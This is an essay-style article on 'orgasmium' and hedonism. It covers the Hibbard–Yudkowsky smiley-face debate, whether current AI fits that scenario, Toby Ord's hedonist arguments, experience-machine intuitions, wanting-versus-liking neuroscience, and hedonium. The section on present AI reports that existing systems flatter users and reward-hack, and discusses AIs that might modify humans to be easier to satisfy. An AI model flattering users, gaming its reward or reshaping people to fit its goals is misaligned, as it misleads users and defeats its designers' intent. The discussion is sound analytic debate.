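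Hibbard seems right that molecular smiley faces are a poor prediction. Yudkowsky showed that the training examples allow a rule that would count such faces, but not that an AI would adopt it. Every learning system favours some rules over others, and designers can add pictures of smileys to the training set with the label "not a person". But Hibbard kept assuming that what an AI can recognize determines what it will pursue. Yudkowsky later pointed out to a reader that an AI that never confuses smiles with happiness is a problem for a plan to reward it for smiles, because it will go on pursuing smiles.

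A perfect concept of a human smile doesn't solve the problem either. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence with that concept would tear off your face, fix it in "a permanent smile" and make endless copies of it.

The objection closest to orgasmium came from Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the thread, who said that Hibbard's AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard answered that the AI should aim at "long-term life satisfaction", which most people see in those who are active and have love, meaningful work and good conversation, not in someone whose pleasure centre is permanently on. This is a good answer, but it gives up pleasure as the goal and still depends on the AI pursuing what people mean by satisfaction.

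*The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) later acknowledged a different fault in the idea, which was that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot. His admission is more relevant to orgasmium than the smiley faces are, because the AI would be measuring satisfaction correctly and the modified humans might be truly satisfied.

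### Whether the scenario fits present AI

Developers train the neural networks behind today's chatbots to predict text, most of it by humans, and then use feedback on their answers to adjust their behaviour, rather than building them around a one-line goal. When a user tells such a system to maximize happiness, it interprets this English sentence using what it has learned from people, who rarely mean orgasmium when they talk about happiness. The LessWrong page defines the complexity of value in terms of an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", so in that form the thesis doesn't directly cover systems that learn from human data. However, the page warns that such data may leave out crucial distinctions.

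Feedback can still produce measurement errors, because a user's approval is only a sign that an answer is good, as a smile is only a sign of happiness. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject Yudkowsky's forecasts, but they agree that existing systems flatter users and engage in reward hacking, scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Both are milder forms of the same error as the smiley faces. Neither is a step towards orgasmium, which would require a system that cares only about real pleasure.

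Barnett and his colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI strange preferences nobody intended, much as evolution produced people who enjoy ice cream. Barnett and his colleagues think this is a bad comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They prefer to compare training to upbringing. Someone raised where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. They conclude, "You do get what you train for." Quintin Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that learning from human writing makes AI systems more like humans. If they are right,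 AI should pick up something like the usual human mixture of values, and few people want only pleasure.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They accept that human concepts may become part of what drives an AI, but they don't expect it to pursue those concepts as people mean them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. It might want to preserve humanity, for example, but only after editing people to suit its other preferences.

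None of this is a forecast of orgasmium. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI to have complicated preferences that are "practically impossible to predict", and a wish for pure pleasure would be neither complicated nor hard to predict. They also doubt Yudkowsky's 2009 example of a future that has everything except novelty, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI from acting before they had finished. Orgasmium is similarly implausible as an accident. It requires designers to get exactly what they asked for, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods are precise enough to make an AI care about real pleasure and nothing else.

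The disagreement about present AI is harder to settle. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found and fixed problems, and they expect this to continue as AI gradually becomes more powerful. But people could correct all of those models, so their good behaviour is limited evidence about an AI that nobody can correct. The comparison with upbringing also assumes that an AI takes on values roughly as a child does. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, give so little weight to good behaviour in current systems that it is hard to see what could change their minds before it was too late. A review in Lawfare concludes that they haven't settled how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

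Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could one day avoid having to list everything people value by building an AI that tries to do what people mean, or what people would want if they were wiser and knew more. Both doubt that anyone could do this with current methods. Such an AI would make orgasmium only if people, on reflection, wanted it.

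## Readers who would accept orgasmium, and where the two sides part

Some of Yudkowsky's readers see nothing wrong with orgasmium, and several said so in comments under the posts that argue against it. The most careful defence of the theory behind it came from a commenter who signed as "Toby" under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* in November 2007. This was almost certainly the moral philosopher Toby Ord. A couple of weeks later, a commenter signing as Toby Ord made the same argument about the November post under *Fake Utility Functions* and suggested continuing it when Yudkowsky next visited Oxford.

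### The hedonist case

Ord granted most of what Yudkowsky had said about the pills that simulate the joy of discovery. He agreed that people aim at many things besides happiness, and thought this could be good, because someone who helps a lover out of love ends up happier than someone who does it to feel happy. But he thought Yudkowsky had addressed only psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately pursue only their own happiness, which Ord also thought false. Ord accepted ethical hedonism, the claim that happiness is the only thing that is good for a person, whether or not the person wants it. On this view, Yudkowsky could fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if somebody slipped it into his drink.

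"Good for a person" here means only that something improves that person's life, whether or not it is morally good. *In Defense of Happiness*, a philosophical reply to the experience machine, gives the example of pleasure at someone else's misfortune, which is morally repugnant but may still improve the life of the person who feels it.

Ord gave three reasons for his view. The first was that almost everything people want for themselves makes them happier, and when they ask whether they would want it without the happiness, they often find they wouldn't. He suspected that people who think they still would want it haven't really managed to imagine the happiness gone. He also thought that nothing can improve a life without affecting the person's mental states, and that happiness best explains why some mental states are better than others.

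His last reason was that the main rival theory, on which a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied, counts too many preferences. He and his wife each want the other's life to go well, so the theory would count their interests twice as much as a single person's. It also counts preferences based on false beliefs, such as wanting a Ferrari because you think Ferraris are safe. He thought that excluding the unsuitable preferences left a theory close to hedonism.

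These reasons are weaker against Yudkowsky than against the preference theory. Yudkowsky rejects the claim about mental states outright, since he would mind living in a holodeck even if he never found out. And if a failure of imagination can explain away every counterexample, it is hard to see what would count as a real one. Ord admitted that he wasn't completely convinced, though he found his view far more convincing than any rival.

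Ord also held that people live most ethically when they maximize the sum of everyone's happiness. Another reader asked how he would avoid the conclusion that everyone should become a wirehead in a vat. The reader also described a more extreme case, in which the universe becomes computers that endlessly rerun one simulation of a person in an ultimate state of happiness. The reader asked whether people should want that, or whether the greatest sum could come about in some other way.

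Ord did not answer in the thread, and his premises allow him few replies. He used "happiness" broadly, so he could say that the best kind is richer than bare bliss. But with limited resources, the greatest sum would still come from repeating whichever kind gives the most happiness for the resources it uses. He defended the theory without proposing that anyone act on it, and said in December that he would have strong reservations about giving an AI happiness as its goal, because he was uncertain and a mistake would matter so much.

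One reader went further, replying to *In Praise of Boredom* that there was no reason not to "collapse" into orgasmium, at least after people had met their other utilitarian obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere in the multiverse. The condition matters because orgasmium can't help anybody. A hedonistic utilitarian should therefore put off becoming orgasmium as long as there is enough useful work to do, which could be a very long time.

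In 2013 a LessWrong commenter asked whether the forum was now "collectively anti-orgasmium". The commenter argued that orgasmium is by definition the more pleasant option, so refusing it is a mistake under hedonistic utilitarianism, leaving aside what one could do for others. The commenter compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of a dying woman who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural, and thought he had declared discovery a terminal value because he couldn't stand the idea that it is only a means to happiness.

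Other readers pointed out that the woman is probably confused about what "natural" means, and that learning some chemistry might change her mind. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have made a similar mistake, since he agrees that the pills may feel better than science and refuses them anyway. The comparison works only for someone who already thinks happiness is all that matters.

A better reply accepted the hedonist's goal but gave even convinced hedonists a reason to delay. Turning people into orgasmium would take a great deal of science, and with more research people might always find a more intense pleasure. Once everyone is orgasmium, nobody is left to look for one, or for a better argument against hedonism. The reason to delay gets weaker as people searching for these things find less.

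### Does not wanting a state show that it lacks value?

Ord's example was a person who, after a brain malfunction, sincerely tries to lose happiness, education, knowledge and friends. Succeeding would make this person's life worse, so wanting something doesn't make it good for you. But the example doesn't favour hedonism in particular, because the person would lose everything that any sensible theory counts as good.

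Yudkowsky asked why he should listen to someone who told him that only happiness was good for him, when he neither pursued only happiness nor thought he should. He said that moral questions can have surprising answers, but that he would be very surprised by a valid argument for hedonistic utilitarianism and would need to see it. Ord called the score "nil all". He and Yudkowsky had opposing intuitions, and he thought the real debate hadn't begun.

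Ord was right that a refusal doesn't disprove hedonism. But his own first reason relies on people saying they would no longer want something if it brought them no happiness. If those answers are evidence for hedonism, he also has to count it as evidence against hedonism when people say, on reflection, that they would still want the thing.

A hedonist could avoid this problem by finding evidence that doesn't depend on wants. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a guest essay on a website about utilitarianism, tries to do this by comparing how reliable different ways of forming moral beliefs are. People are good at noticing what their experiences are like, for example that a sound is loud. According to the essay, they can learn that pleasure is good in the same way, and this way of learning is more trustworthy than other sources of moral belief. But even if looking inward can show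 that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is. A person can't find out whether a friend is real, for instance, by examining an experience. The argument needs the further claim that people should distrust all their other moral beliefs.

Utilitarians disagree about this. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports strong intuitions on both sides and leans towards satisfying idealized preferences, roughly what a being would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Cooijmans (2014), in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, calls preference utilitarianism a false god, but sometimes wonders whether it and hedonistic utilitarianism are the same thing in different forms. The same future would be best on both views if everyone, on reflection, wanted only the greatest total of pleasure.

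If people learned everything relevant about orgasmium and still didn't want it, that would settle the question for someone who thinks idealized preferences determine what is good, but not for Ord. The two sides would first need an argument, which no survey can provide, about whether something can be good for a person who would reject it even after full reflection.

### Are intuitions about the experience machine reliable?

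In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser (2011) adapts Nozick's experience machine to make it much closer to orgasmium. Scientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that gives you pleasure beyond any orgasm for the rest of an abnormally long life. They will then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so nobody can ever interfere. Muehlhauser says most people turn this down and begin to realize they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love.

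Several commenters distrusted these answers. One thought the word "machine" made people picture something like a morphine pump, and suggested describing a computer that runs the best possible world for you, whose only drawback is that you live there alone. Another reader said that being cut off from everyone felt wrong, but would probably still accept the machine if the only alternative was ordinary life. So some of the resistance seems to come from the description, though the computer world also offers a varied life, which orgasmium doesn't.

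A third commenter thought that what people say they would do is almost worthless as evidence, and pointed to the hold that *World of Warcraft* has on its players. The commenter expected the streets to be empty if experience machines were easy to get. That may be a good prediction, but people's use of the machines wouldn't show that the machines are good for them, just as heroin addiction doesn't show that heroin is good for people.

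The same reader guessed that humans evolved to value a pleasure less when its source is imaginary, as a safeguard against losing themselves in daydreams. If so, people might refuse the machine even if contact with reality had no value of its own. But evolution also explains why people like pleasure, which rewarded behaviour that spread their genes. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the love of reality, it also discredits the love of pleasure.

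Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) argues from how people respond to sexual ecstasy. They rarely complain that it lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it, and most would like more. The essay suggests that if the ecstasy were far more intense and never had to end, no one would wish it to stop.

Orgasmium can't wish for anything, so if nobody inside it complained, that wouldn't be a sign of approval. Wanting an orgasm to last longer is also different from wanting nothing else forever. And if people's behaviour is evidence of what is good, that includes getting up afterwards and doing other things.

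In the 2013 discussion, a reader used a thought experiment by Alonzo Fyfe that doesn't depend on how people feel about machines. A mad scientist kidnaps you and your child and offers you a choice. Your child can be tortured while you receive fake reports that the child is living happily, or your child can live happily while you see and hear fake torture. Either way, you will forget having chosen. According to Fyfe, the vast majority of parents say they would choose the second option, although it would make them miserable.

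This is good evidence that people want more than their own happiness, but not evidence against hedonistic utilitarianism, because a hedonistic utilitarian would also choose to spare the child. Another LessWrong thread contains a better test. A reader had written that he valued only happiness, though not his own in particular. Someone asked whether he would then welcome becoming demented in five years, if this made him slightly happier and nobody else less happy. Anyone who says no cares about something other than total happiness.

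One could test how much of the resistance is attachment to the familiar by telling people that they have been in an experience machine all along and asking whether they want to leave. Those who prefer to stay may simply like the life they have, while those who want to leave for a less pleasant reality care about reality itself. This test would work for Nozick's machine but not for orgasmium, which has no memory, so nobody could try it and then describe it.

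### Wanting and liking

Muehlhauser agrees that people can be wrong about their own desires, so he adds evidence from neuroscience. The brain has overlapping but separate systems for wanting something and for liking it. If people wanted only pleasure, we would expect wanting and liking to rise and fall together.

Researchers can measure liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats and human infants lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water and gape when they taste something bitter. Hungry rats lick their lips more at a sweet taste than full rats do, just as people enjoy food more when they are hungry. Researchers can measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward.

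One experiment Muehlhauser cites, by Peciña and colleagues in 2003, used mutant mice with raised levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. These mice wanted sweet food more than normal mice did, working harder for it and being harder to distract, but they showed no stronger signs of liking it when they got it.

There is also evidence from people. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients find chocolate milk as pleasant as before. Drugs that block dopamine reduce the desire for cocaine and amphetamine but not the pleasure of taking them.

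A later study by Tindell and colleagues (2009) makes it harder to argue that the mice were pursuing pleasure because they expected more of it than they got. The researchers gave rats very salty solutions, which rats normally dislike, when they were short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats had never enjoyed such strong salt, so they couldn't have learned to expect pleasure from it, but their brains immediately showed the activity associated with wanting it. The study shows that wanting doesn't have to come from remembered pleasure, but it doesn't show that the rats wanted something they wouldn't enjoy, because rats that are short of salt also like the taste.

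Muehlhauser also suggests that people confuse wanting with liking because single neurons in the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain, can carry signals for both. This explanation is more speculative, since sharing a neuron doesn't obviously make two feelings hard to tell apart.

He concludes that people want more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximize pleasure therefore won't make it safe. One commenter objected that the machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. The experiments show that wanting and liking can occur without each other, but they don't show that people need Costa Rica or friends.

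Another commenter set out the argument that Muehlhauser had refuted: people want only pleasure, and an AI should maximize whatever people want, so the AI should maximize pleasure. The commenter agreed that this argument fails and asked who was making it. Ord certainly wasn't, since he had rejected the first premise in 2007. His claim was about what is good for mice or people, and no fact about what motivates them contradicts it.

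The evidence may even help the hedonist a little. In people, drugs that raise dopamine make them want more of the drug without making them like it more. Someone who craves a drug they no longer enjoy wants something besides pleasure, but few would say that satisfying the craving is good for them. Here liking seems a better guide than wanting to what is good for a person. However, people can also reject a craving because it ruins their work or friendships, so the case doesn't show that pleasure is the only good.

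Existing experiments suggest that not all wanting aims at pleasure, and further experiments could settle the question. Drawing a conclusion about orgasmium from that finding also requires the premise that satisfying people's wants is good for them, which Ord denies.

### Would uniform bliss be anyone's happiness?

So far both sides have assumed that orgasmium would work. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted it, arguing that a mind without variety in its experience couldn't have the greatest possible pleasure. Another had found that long periods of euphoria become less pleasurable, but thought the problem might disappear if the mind had no sense of time passing. Human brains get used to pleasure, but an engineer building a mind from scratch might be able to leave out that tendency.

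In the 2013 discussion, a reader objected that becoming orgasmium would mean ceasing to exist, and that the result would not be "me in any meaningful sense". Ord accepted both that a world where Mary is happier is better for Mary and that pleasure adds to the total no matter who feels it. If becoming orgasmium ends Mary's existence, its pleasure isn't hers, and she has no selfish reason to want it. A hedonistic utilitarian can still recommend it, because the pleasure still counts toward the total. Whether Mary would survive depends on whether a person can lose every memory and plan and still be the same person.

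Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, questions whether the simulated person in the challenge to Ord, run over and over, would really be happy. A computer program manipulates symbols by rules, and Armstrong argues that it can have real understanding only if its symbols correspond to things in reality. Suppose the simulated person is happy about a friend. If no such friend exists, the symbol for the friend corresponds to nothing, and the program may be more like a description of a happy person than a happy person. Copying it a trillion times might then add no happiness.

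A commenter on the post replied that if hedonium needs a more complex mind, this only limits how much pleasure fits into a given amount of matter. An animal might be as happy as a human. Armstrong's objection is also weaker against orgasmium in the strict sense, because a blissful substance with no thoughts has no symbol for a friend or anything else. The objection applies to it only if pleasure itself has to be about something, which a theory of pleasure would have to settle.

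*illusionists should try to build hedonium*, by Jack Thompson, proposes to look for such a theory and then use it. Thompson is an illusionist about consciousness. In his version, illusionists accept that a burnt finger really hurts, but they deny that the pain is something private and immaterial that science can't describe. On this view, the pain is a state of the brain, so anyone who builds the right physical system has built a real pain or a real pleasure.

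Thompson's plan starts with gathering what philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists know about pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Researchers would then list signs that a system is having such an experience, design simple mechanisms for pleasure and pain, and look for those mechanisms in present and future AI systems. If creating pleasure turned out to be cheap, they would create some. Thompson admits that neuroscience is far from ready for this, but people will soon make lasting decisions about AI systems that might be able to suffer. He puts the chance that illusionism is true at about 60%, and is about 75% confident that some form of the project is worthwhile.

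Thompson thinks happiness is good, other things being equal, and that people should create more of it if they can do so with few resources and without giving up much else. He doesn't want to fill the universe with hedonium. Yudkowsky's argument for many terminal values is compatible with this, since happiness can be one of them. A person could want some hedonium to exist and still regard a universe with nothing else in it as a disaster.

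A critic replied that illusionists deny the feelings that make pleasure worth having. On that reading, Thompson would be designing the smallest system that falsely believes it is happy. Thompson says illusionists deny only some supposed properties of feelings, not the feelings themselves. But he must then find which physical features of pleasure make it good. People often laugh when they are pleased, for example, but an animal's pleasure may matter just as much without laughter. Thompson has doubts about whether anyone can identify these features. Until someone does, a laboratory could build a device that met every item on the list of signs, and people would still disagree about whether it produced any happiness.
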